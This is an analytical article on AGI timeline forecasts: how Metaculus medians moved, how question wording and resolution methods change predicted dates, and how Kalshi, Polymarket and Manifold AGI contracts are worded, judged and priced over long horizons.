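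The weak question shows how large this effect can be. Around the turn of 2025, Anthony Aguirre's question page gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. No system had qualified by the September date. If forecasters remove that first 25% and rescale the rest, the new median is the old 62.5% point, which is close to the end of 2027 on a smooth curve through the three dates. The actual median on 30 October 2025 was 17 October 2027. So the weak date could have slipped by ten months in 2025 just because time passed, without any bad news about AI.

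The passage of time without AGI explains less of the rise on the strong question. In February 2025 its lower quartile was October 2026, so less than a quarter of the probability was on dates up to the end of October 2025. Assuming a similar curve, the passing months alone would have moved the median by a little over a year, but it moved by more than three years.

If the date drifted in one direction for years, anyone could beat the crowd by moving its date one more step the same way. Correctly predicting that a date will fall by five years at some point isn't enough to show that the trend is predictable, since a volatile forecast may both fall and rise by that much. The strong median was June 2036 at one time in July 2022 and July 2043 in September, so predictions of a five-year fall and a five-year rise would both have been right within months. A more useful test is whether the overall trend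 can be extended, which someone tried to do in March 2023.

### The straight line that pointed to October 2025

In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, LessWrong user Gabe M plotted the strong question's median against the date Metaculus recorded it and fitted a straight line. The median was moving 5.5 years earlier each calendar year. He extended the line to 9 October 2025, when the predicted date would match the day of prediction, meaning that AGI had arrived.

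In late March 2023 the line put the predicted date at about the end of 2039, some 16.5 years away. The predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed, so the gap shrank by 6.5 years per year. At that rate, it would close in a little over two and a half years.

Gabe M's first straight-line fit to the Metaculus forecasts was already more than six years off at its right-hand end, in March 2023, when the actual median was only about ten years away. As gwern remarked, the plot looked like an upside-down V. The date rose slowly through 2021 and then fell sharply, so a straight line averaged two opposite trends. Gabe M then fitted a line only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards. This line fell by 16 years per year and put AGI on 31 October 2023. His first line also depended on when the data was downloaded, since an earlier download had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and an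 arrival in June 2025.

Another user, dsj, thought the community had made one steep update early in 2022 and that the date had since been roughly flat, or perhaps falling slowly with a lot of noise, rather than following a line or a V. The user also warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance.

Another problem with extending the line is that it assumes AI will keep surprising forecasters in the same direction and by the same amount, and that they won't learn from this. If the crowd had believed the line, it would have moved its median to 2025 immediately, ending the steady fall.

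AGI had not arrived by 31 October 2023 or by 9 October 2025. Three weeks after the second date, the median forecast on the strong question was June 2033, nearly two years later than the median in spring 2023. dsj's nearly flat reading came closest of the three.

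## How much does the wording of a question change the date?

In the latest 2026 reading, the Metaculus crowd expected weak AGI in September 2027 and strong AGI in November 2030. The two groups of forecasters presumably overlap a good deal, so most of the 38-month gap comes from what each question counts as AGI. The crowd gave weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, but strong AGI only about a 40% chance by that date, if the probability between the quartiles is spread evenly.

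The gap between the weak and strong questions' dates was almost 15 years in March 2022, 5 years and 1 month in December 2024, and 5 years and 8 months in October 2025, so adding a fixed number of years to the weak date doesn't reliably give the strong one. If the weak question stays open because nobody has run its tests, its date could even move past the strong question's.

People can reasonably give different dates for different tasks, such as building a model car and finishing an Atari game. Giving different dates for what looks like the same event is more worrying, because then it's unclear which date they believe.

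### Five wordings put to superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. From November 2022 to February 2023, the institute gave participants a follow-up survey without incentives or teamwork. Hadshar and the institute published both sets of answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* These are the superforecasters' medians:

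| Event | Setting | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests | Tournament | 32–34 | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament | 27–32 | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or has a comparably profound effect | Survey | 78 | 13% by 2070 |
| "Transformative AI", defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year | Survey | 78 | 3.8% by 2070 |
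| World output grows more than 15% in a year | Tournament | 34 | 2.75% by 2100 |
| The same | Survey | 78 | 3% by 2100 |

The four tests closely resemble those in Metaculus's strong question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass them by 2060. If their probability that Bostrom would say AGI exists rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077, roughly 17 years later. Both forecasts come from the tournament and had the same incentives.

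The next comparison is less clean because the questions differed in more than wording. If the probability is spread evenly over time, the forecast for Bostrom's verdict comes to about 42% by 2070, while the superforecasters in the survey gave full substitution for human labour only a 13% chance by then. But about 30 people answered the Bostrom question, and they may have been those with the most interest in AI. The 78 who answered the survey had no teammates to challenge them and nothing to gain from answering carefully. OpenAI also released ChatGPT early in the survey period, though that should have raised the survey forecasts.

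The institute asked about 15% growth in both the tournament and the survey. The superforecasters' answer barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, even though the survey had more than twice as many of them and offered no incentives. That suggests the drop from 42% to 13% comes mostly from the wording. But this is only one check, and it fails for the domain experts, whose answer fell from 25% among five people in the tournament to 5% among 23 in the survey.

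Forecasts on the growth question are also inconsistent with those on transformative AI. The survey's definition of transformative AI doesn't mention AI, only a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. The chance of this happening by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Yet the superforecasters gave 3.8% by 2070 when the event was called transformative AI, and 3% by 2100 when it was called growth. All 58 experts gave 16% and 10%, and the 23 domain experts among them gave 15% and 5%.

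Many of the experts seem to have answered based on the label and ignored the definition below it. Forecasters on Metaculus could do the same, since the question's title refers to a "general AI system" and the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari appears only in the resolution criteria.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tested this more cleanly in October 2023, when it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and randomly assigned them different wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply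 than human workers. The survey told both groups to think about what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

Within each wording, half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for three fixed points, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The lower two rows of this table come from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which includes the raw answers:

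| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined curve reaches 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| Combined curve reaches 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer for years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer for the chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The respondents put the date for machines doing every job 69 years after the date for machines doing every task, but the date for jobs should be the same or earlier. According to *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong article by a former AI Impacts employee, Katja Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to cover a whole occupation, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

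The wording also made a large difference in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two wordings was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

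The 2116 date is not very reliable. Half the respondents gave no answer for dates more than 50 years ahead, so their later dates come from extending a fitted curve. Adamczewski also found that opinion on jobs was split, with one cluster of researchers near 0% for the end of the century and another near 100%, so the average reflects the views of very few of them. But the gap between the question wordings is just as visible in the raw answers, which don't depend on a fitted curve.

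Nobody knows what causes the 69-year gap. One possible cause is that only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the job group may have allowed for wars or a collapse. But to add that many years, they would have had to think such a disaster quite likely within a few decades, and the former employee doubts that most of them read the wording so closely.

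Perhaps respondents ignored the instruction about adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces. If so, they were predicting that employers will keep hiring people for half a century after machines can do the work better and for less money. That might be true of a few protected professions, but it's hard to believe of most jobs.

Another possibility is that "task" makes respondents think of desk work, while "occupation" also makes them think of surgeons and electricians. Grace and colleagues raised this in their preprint, based on their question testing. Grace explains in her *FAQ* on the method that test respondents talked aloud about how they understood the survey as they took it. But this explanation would mean that robotics needs more than 50 years to catch up, even with help from machines that already do all mental work better than people.

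The examples respondents considered first may also affect their answers. The job group began with truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. The task group began with four items from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and writing a hit song. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks. People who have just thought about one of the last jobs to be automated will probably give a later date for "all jobs" than people who have just thought about a task like folding laundry.

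The former employee's best guess is that the cause is what people imagine a task to be. The most likely explanation does seem to be that people picture desk work and are also influenced by easy examples. AI Impacts could test part of this with its existing data by checking whether people who happened to receive harder tasks gave later dates for "every task".

The answer format also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people either to name years or to give probabilities for fixed years. On the task wording, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for the same event put it 34 years away. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

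Question wording could also affect comparisons between platforms. Metaculus forecasters draw a probability curve over future dates, which is a little like naming years, while traders who price a contract on "AGI before 2030" give a probability for a fixed year. If fixed-year questions produce later dates here, as they do in surveys, markets would point to later dates than Metaculus even with the same definition and the same people. The effect may not carry over, since Metaculus forecasters can see their whole curve and traders can lose money if their prices for different years are inconsistent.

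Adamczewski found that the news had reported the survey's task result far more widely than its job result, and proposed merging the two into a single estimate with a median of 2073. Merging them stops people from picking the date they like, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the merged figure doesn't estimate the date of either one.

### Who or what decides that AGI has arrived

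The wordings also differ in how someone would eventually settle the question, and each method can go wrong in its own way.

A checklist of benchmarks, like Metaculus's, gives too early a date for AGI if a system can pass the tests while lacking abilities that nobody thought to list. The XPT superforecasters apparently expected this, since they predicted that the four tests would be passed well before Bostrom's verdict. A checklist gives too late a date if one minor item is met long after the rest, as could happen with the Atari game on the weak question.

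A named judge can weigh all the evidence, including abilities that nobody foresaw when the question was written. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's standards as well as the technology. The date will be later if the judge is cautious or keeps raising the standard, and earlier if the judge is easily impressed by fluent conversation. The judge also has to be alive to decide. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the superforecasters' 75% makes sense only if they were predicting what he would say if he were alive, or expected somebody to stand in for him.

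A panel vote depends less on one person's quirks, but the members may share a bias. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on whether "industry experts" agreed, and one trader refused to bet because they thought such experts were biased. People who sell AI may be too quick to say that AGI has arrived, while a panel of sceptics would be too slow.

Panel votes are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that members had forecast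 a share of votes. Someone who is sure that 23 out of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" should think there is almost no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. The institute accepted the criticism, and its *Introducing LEAP* now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid".

An economic outcome is harder to dispute because statistical offices publish the numbers, but it will usually come late because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about the Samotsvety group's forecasts, warns that the most dangerous systems could exist before the economy shows their effect. As an alternative test, the comment mentions the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every earlier year's.

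A growth test could be met years after AGI arrives. In 2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 7.4% a year for world growth five years after AGI, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. If they are right, a test that requires 15% would probably still be unmet at that point. A growth test could also be met too early, if something other than AGI caused a boom. The XPT version at least avoids counting a rebound from a slump, since output has to beat the highest earlier year by 15%.

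A company's statement that it has built AGI is the easiest criterion to check but the weakest evidence of what a system can do. A company may make the claim too early because it needs investors, or too late because it fears regulators. A loosely written contract might have paid out when OpenAI's president said "we're there" in September 2026, but companies have been slow to make the claim formally. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release resolved No, and in late October 2025 forecasters on the site gave a 1% chance that any major lab would claim AGI that year.

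Many questions combine several methods of resolution. Forecasters on Metaculus's weak question, for instance, have to consider the four tests, what developers might claim, and how the panel might vote.

### Precise tests or the ordinary meaning

Critics object that the Metaculus questions forecast when a system will pass a list of tests, which is not the same as forecasting AGI. Someone worried about office jobs, for example, learns little from a forecast of when a robot will assemble a model Ferrari. A system that did all office work but couldn't control a robot would change the world without resolving the strong question, and one that passed all four tests might still be unable to run a company.

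In Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that meets the Metaculus criteria will fall short of AGI. The market resolves when the Metaculus question does, to Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI and to No if he is comfortable with the name. His rough standard is whether the system has a fundamental limitation that keeps it from tasks like developing medicines or fighting a war, or only needs more resources. In April 2026, Yes traded at 76%.

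That is weak support for the objection, since only seven people had traded. The price isn't quite the probability of Yes, because the creator may resolve the market somewhere between Yes and No, based on a poll of AI safety researchers he likes. Traders are also betting on how one person will feel, probably some years from now, which is the weakness that the precise tests were meant to avoid.

People usually defend precise criteria on the grounds that nobody can score a forecast without them. The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own predictions each year in his *State of AI Report*, and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them to count as fully correct. He marked two of his ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027", with no definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an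 article in Korean on whether the prediction can be scored, points out that it isn't clear what he could grade it against. A supporter could probably find a system in 2027 to call AGI, and a critic could find something that system can't do.

The defence of precise questions is the stronger argument if the goal is to judge how good forecasters are. A precise question may not measure what readers care about, but they can see how far off it is and adjust. If the question is vague, forecasters may be predicting different events, and the median of their answers has no clear meaning. The critics are right about headlines, though, which usually report "AGI by 2030" without the tests used to define it.

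Platforms can reduce the problem by asking the same people several precisely worded versions of a question, as the XPT did more or less by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute asked its LEAP panel for dates for both AGI, defined by how well and how cheaply AI does non-physical jobs, and the "rapid progress" scenario.

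## What do the AGI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold bet on?

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, let people bet real money on AGI. Their main AGI contracts pay out when a company says it has AGI, without any test of the system, so the prices forecast company announcements. Most of Manifold's play-money AGI markets are about the technology itself, and someone has to judge whether it has arrived.

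Kalshi's rules and prices below come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, two pages from a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's contracts. Polymarket's come from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), and the yearly Manifold prices from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*

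| Contract | What it takes for Yes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | April 2026: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI | June 2026: 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created AGI | June 2026: 12% before 2027 |
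| Manifold, yearly series | Somebody creates and publicly announces an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | 5% before 2027 (February 2026), 15% before 2028 (May 2026) |
| Manifold, copy of Metaculus's strong question | One system passes Metaculus's four tests | April 2026: the year 2036 |

Contract titles can mislead. Traders see Kalshi's OpenAI contract under the heading "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but Kalshi registered it with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under the more accurate name "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" (CFTC, *Designated Contract Market Products*, 2024).

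### How much money is behind the prices?

There is very little money behind the Polymarket price. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed $78,000 of trading by 504 people in June 2026. Standing offers to trade totaled $9,139, so a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price a long way. The 25 most recent trades covered about six days and added up to less than $300. By comparison, people bet more than $47 million on Kalshi's market on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, according to Fortune (2026).

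Polymarket's 2025 version of the contract had more activity, with $358,000 of trading by 1,000 people, according to Struct. Early that year, traders gave OpenAI about a 27% chance of announcing AGI by 31 December. By the end, Yes was trading at a tenth of a cent, and the contract resolved No. That result is only weak evidence against the traders' forecast, since an event with a 27% chance fails to happen nearly three times out of four.

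The price of the 2026 version has been oddly steady. At the end of 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026. If the chance had been 13%, spread evenly over the year, it should have fallen to about 7% by mid-June without an announcement, but Yes was still trading at 11.5 to 13 cents. Perhaps traders had come to see an announcement as more likely in the second half of the year. Or few of them may have thought it worth tying up money to correct a price that was a few cents too high.

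Kalshi's prices had a clearer fault on 28 March 2026, when PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed the any-company contract at 51% for an announcement before 1 April 2028 and 48% for one before 1 July 2028. The second can't be less likely, because any announcement made before April is also made before July. A trader who bought No on April for 49 cents and Yes on July for 48 would have paid 97 cents for contracts that were certain to return at least a dollar. Fees, or the gap between buying and selling prices, may have cancelled out the 3-cent profit. Either way, a difference of a few points between two of these prices doesn't mean much.

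### What counts as an announcement?

Kalshi wrote its any-company contract more carefully than its OpenAI contract, whose rule is a single sentence. In Solflare's copy of the any-company rules, a company must explicitly say that it "has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, using either the full term or the abbreviation. Claims about "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count, and the rules don't set any test for the system itself.

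Kalshi's any-company contract accepts an AGI announcement from almost any company, public or private, as long as at least two of the business news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile. Plenty of AI start-ups could meet that condition, and one with little reputation to lose could trigger the contract with a press release. This probably explains much of why the contract trades so far above the OpenAI one. For an announcement before 2030, Kalshi's traders gave 57% for any company in late March and 44% for OpenAI in April.

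Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made three statements in 2026 that test the contracts' wording. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang replied "I think we've achieved AGI" and then hedged. That shouldn't count, since he seems to have used "we" to mean the world rather than Nvidia, and Fridman's definition was unusual. Roytburg (2026) reports that Huang declared on X in September that OpenAI's Astra had reached AGI. That shouldn't count either, since he was speaking about another company's model.

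In August, Jensen Huang told investors on an earnings call that Nvidia had "achieved AGI", then almost immediately dismissed the milestone as "senseless", according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*. Anyone holding Yes could argue that this met Kalshi's rule to the letter, because a listed company's chief executive had used one of the four approved verbs on a formal occasion. The counterargument is that a passing remark isn't an official announcement, especially when the speaker immediately dismisses it. Kalshi doesn't appear to have counted the remark, which is the sensible reading, though the rule's wording doesn't require it.

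Polymarket's rule is looser. Greg Brockman is surely an official representative of OpenAI, but people could disagree about whether his personal opinion that "we're there" counts as an announcement that the company has created AGI. His statement would not satisfy Kalshi's any-company rule, because it doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

Executives can also settle such bets on purpose. At the end of a Coinbase earnings call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words because traders had bet on whether anyone would say them. He later called it trolling. An early 2026 instalment of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts that market at $50,000, not much smaller than Polymarket's AGI contract. Orrery, another market-tracking site, listed a Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would say "AGI" on its May 2026 earnings call.

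### Why would a company announce AGI, or keep quiet?

OpenAI used to have a financial reason to announce AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its board decides when the company has built AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would fall outside its licences and commercial terms with Microsoft. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have kept its best system from its biggest partner. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and one trader expected its growing influence to raise the standard for any claim of AGI.

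Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reported in late April that the two companies' AGI agreement had since ended. Without it, announcing AGI is closer to ordinary publicity. An announcement could still attract customers, investors and staff, and a company might make one early if it fears a rival will claim AGI first. But the claim invites ridicule if the product disappoints, and it could lead to shareholder lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

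A contract that requires a company to announce AGI might not pay out even if a company had built it, because that company might have the strongest reason to say nothing. One commenter on Manifold's 2028 market thinks that laboratories will want to "go dark" once AI can improve itself, because public models let competitors copy their advances quickly. OpenAI has already used an internal model to generate its Navier–Stokes proof, so the public doesn't see everything a laboratory has.

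These contracts can therefore pay out even if AGI hasn't been built, or not pay out even if it has. Traders seem to think the first is much more likely. Kalshi's 64% for an announcement before 2029 is twice the chance of about 32% that Metaculus forecasters gave to strong AGI by then, assuming the probability between their quartiles is spread evenly. The two readings are a month or more apart, and some of the gap must come from the strong AGI question's model car requirement, which an announcement doesn't have to meet. But it would still be a mistake to quote the 64% as the chance of AGI.

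The later Kalshi prices also seem to reflect whether companies will announce AGI more than whether the technology will get there. If no company has announced AGI by the end of 2028, the June prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement during 2029 (7 points out of the remaining 36). If 2029 also passes without one, the implied chance for 2030 is only 7% (2 out of 29). It seems more likely that companies will have stopped using the word than that AI will become less likely to reach AGI each year while it keeps improving. Thin trading in the later deadlines could also produce this pattern.

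### Can insiders bet on company secrets?

An employee who has seen a draft press release knows more than outside forecasters about a contract on a company's announcement. At the end of 2025, The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Bets on OpenAI's latest model had just reached nearly $10 million. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew described a handful of Polymarket accounts whose bets on the two companies over one week had drawn suspicion.

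A Polymarket trader called AlphaRaccoon got 22 of 23 questions right about the year's most popular Google searches and made $1 million. Astral Codex Ten says the trader basically has to be a Google insider, but the trader bet with cryptocurrency and nobody has a good way to identify them.

Kalshi's any-company contract bars anyone with material non-public information. It also bars employees of the news organisations and other sources that Kalshi uses to verify the outcome. The second ban addresses a problem that has already arisen on Polymarket, which once relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War to settle whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the deadline, a false Russian advance appeared on the map, and Polymarket paid out on Yes. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a member of staff. Kalshi tightened its enforcement during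 2026, and Fortune's *Polymarket* page carried news of a crackdown on insider trading in August.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends insider trading. He argues that it hurts other traders but makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who uses the price as information. He is right about the days before an announcement, when an insider who bought Yes at 12 cents would push the price up and alert the public. But the insider's information would be about a press release, and most employees know no better than an outsider what their company will say in 2029. The fear of trading against insiders may also keep traders without inside information away, which would help explain why these markets are so small.

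The small size does limit the temptation, since few people at a leading AI company would risk their jobs for so little money. In June, $1,000 spent on Polymarket's AGI contract at 12 cents would have returned about $8,300 if OpenAI made the announcement, and the purchase itself would have pushed up the price as it was being filled.

### Who decides on Kalshi and Polymarket?

Kalshi's staff decide whether an event meets the rules, and they can be very literal. A contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars was due to settle when a major news source published the number. The *New York Times* published a figure within minutes of the ceremony, without labelling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kalshi stuck with the first. A mistaken story about an AGI announcement could likewise cause a contract to settle incorrectly.

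Ordinary words can cause disputes too. After the Super Bowl, traders on both exchanges argued over the outcome of bets on whether Cardi B would perform, and at least one complained to the CFTC about Kalshi's handling, according to Fortune. The word "announce" could cause similar disputes. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* reports that Kalshi has built an AI agent partly to deal with problems in how it words its contracts.

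Polymarket lets owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes. An approved person proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it. If the challenge goes to a vote, owners lock up their UMA and vote Yes or No, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of it to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to be in the majority, and because voters have no other way to coordinate, the true answer is the obvious choice. Owners also want people to trust the system because that trust supports UMA's price.

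This system is vulnerable because it rewards voters for agreeing with each other, and the truth is only the most likely answer for them to agree on. In March 2025, people who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a Yes while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, which was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99%. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real breakdown among the disputes it covers, and the others honest disagreements about vague rules.

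ClearMarket, which grades how clearly contracts define their outcomes, gave Polymarket's AGI contract a C. The contract accepts both official information from OpenAI and a consensus of credible reporting, but doesn't explain what happens if they conflict. A similar problem arose with a bet of over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most of the press declined at first to call his jacket a suit, then some outlets began to, and the voters deciding the outcome changed sides several times before settling on No. Press coverage of AGI could shift in the same way after a remark like Brockman's, even if OpenAI announced nothing.

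### What happens when a Manifold judge disappears?

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally settles it. A user called RemNi, who later deleted the account, set up the "AGI before" series, which has a separate market for almost every year up to 2048. The definition requires an AI that can reason, plan, learn quickly and learn from experience. RemNi hadn't found a checklist that seemed right, and promised instead to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means.

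Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had to work out what counted as AGI. One proposal in the comments was to copy the market behind the AGI clock on Manifold's AI page. That market resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it. It draws on a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and its criteria were still a draft. Opponents said that many humans would fail such a test if the judges suspected them of being machines, and that the proposal would drop the requirement to learn from experience.

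Others suggested Metaculus's strong question, or a "drop-in remote worker" that can do anything a human employee does through a computer. Some wanted to cancel the whole series and refund everyone, which would have taken back profits traders had already made. The user who led the discussion admitted to betting heavily on No, and another asked for moderators who held no position.

Even the phrase about learning was ambiguous. One trader wondered whether an AI that keeps extensive notes would qualify. In February 2026, three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that trade together through one Manifold account posted that they could learn from mistakes only by writing notes, and that this was one reason not to call them AGI.

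In November 2025, a moderator settled on a compromise that ties the series to another Manifold market, "In what specific year will we hit AGI?" If that market resolves No for a given year and all earlier ones, RemNi's market for that deadline also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before they decide.

The price of AGI before 2028 fell from nearly 50% in early 2025 to 15% in May 2026. When traders on Manifold's 2027 market discussed a similar drop there, one blamed fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model. Another guessed that people had noticed RemNi was gone and expected the moderators to judge the market more conservatively. If the second explanation is even partly right, some of the drop came from the change of judge rather than from changed expectations about AI.

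Like RemNi's series, a market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI or "hint at" it by the end of 2025 lost its judge. About 1,800 people traded on it. The creator had promised to decide personally what counted as a hint, and not to trade. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 with a guest from the ARC-AGI benchmark, one trader argued that this might be enough, while another offered to bet against it at even odds. By then people were asking who would resolve the market if its creator deleted the account. One of them later complained on Manifold that they were now betting on how a moderator would interpret what the creator had meant.

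## Can a market price an event that is years away?

A contract on a distant event can keep a wrong price for years, even if its rules are clear and everyone trusts the judge. Anyone who wants to correct the price has to tie up money until the contract settles, and the profit may be smaller than the interest that money could have earned. AGI adds another problem, because money may no longer matter by the time a correct bet on its arrival pays out.

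### The prices at which nobody gains by trading

Suppose all traders agree that an event has probability p of happening within T years, and each of them could earn a safe return of r a year elsewhere. A Yes contract costs q dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, so it returns p on average. In the bank, the same q dollars would have grown to q(1 + r)^T. Buying Yes therefore makes sense only when

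q < p / (1 + r)^T

A No contract costs 1 − q and returns 1 − p on average, so buying No makes sense only when

q > 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

At any price between those limits, everybody is better off leaving the money in the bank. For an event with a 2% chance, a bank return of 4% a year and four years to run, the limits are about 1.7% and 16.2%. Even a trader who is certain that a contract selling for 15 cents is worth only 2 cents has no reason to trade. She would pay 85 cents for No and get back 98 cents on average, a return of 3.6% a year, which is less than the bank's 4%.

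The range widens as the deadline gets further away. These figures all assume a 4% return:

| Years to run | True chance 2% | True chance 50% | True chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% to 5.8% | 48.1% to 51.9% | 86.5% to 90.4% |
| 4 | 1.7% to 16.2% | 42.7% to 57.3% | 76.9% to 91.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% to 33.8% | 33.8% to 66.2% | 60.8% to 93.2% |

Almost all of the range lies above the true probability when an event is unlikely, and below it when the event is likely. If traders compare the contract with shares that return 10% a year, the four-year range for the 2% event is 1.4% to 33%.

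These limits only determine which wrong prices can survive. Prices for unlikely events tend to be too high because betting on Yes takes less money than betting on No. If a Yes contract that settles in two years is worth 20 cents and sells for 18, a buyer makes 11% on average. If it sells for 22, a trader who thinks that is too high has to buy a No contract worth 80 cents for 78, and makes only 2.6% on average. A bank would pay about 8% over the same two years, so traders will correct the first mistake and ignore the second. When Yes sells for 2 cents, a No contract takes 49 times as much money as a Yes contract.

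When traders also disagree about the probability, the price drifts toward 50% under fairly general conditions, and it drifts further the longer they have to wait for the outcome (Page and Clemen, 2013, *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*).

### Do real prices show this?

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets from Intrade, a betting exchange that has since closed. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger when more than 100 days remained, as they had predicted.

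But lost interest can't easily explain errors of that size. The average market lasted 205 days, and at 4% a year that makes a range only about two points wide. To leave a 15.3% event at 20 cents for 205 days, traders would have to want a return of nearly 11% a year. Political markets were also much further off than the rest. Their events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time, and tied-up money doesn't explain why politics should be worse. Other causes must have contributed, such as people's well-known tendency to overrate small chances.

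The longest Intrade market in the data ran for 649 days, while some AGI contracts have at least four years left. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years and found that it implied errors of over 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, which he considered implausible.

### How much does interest on positions help?

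The two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 they were paying 3.25% and 4%, respectively (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*).

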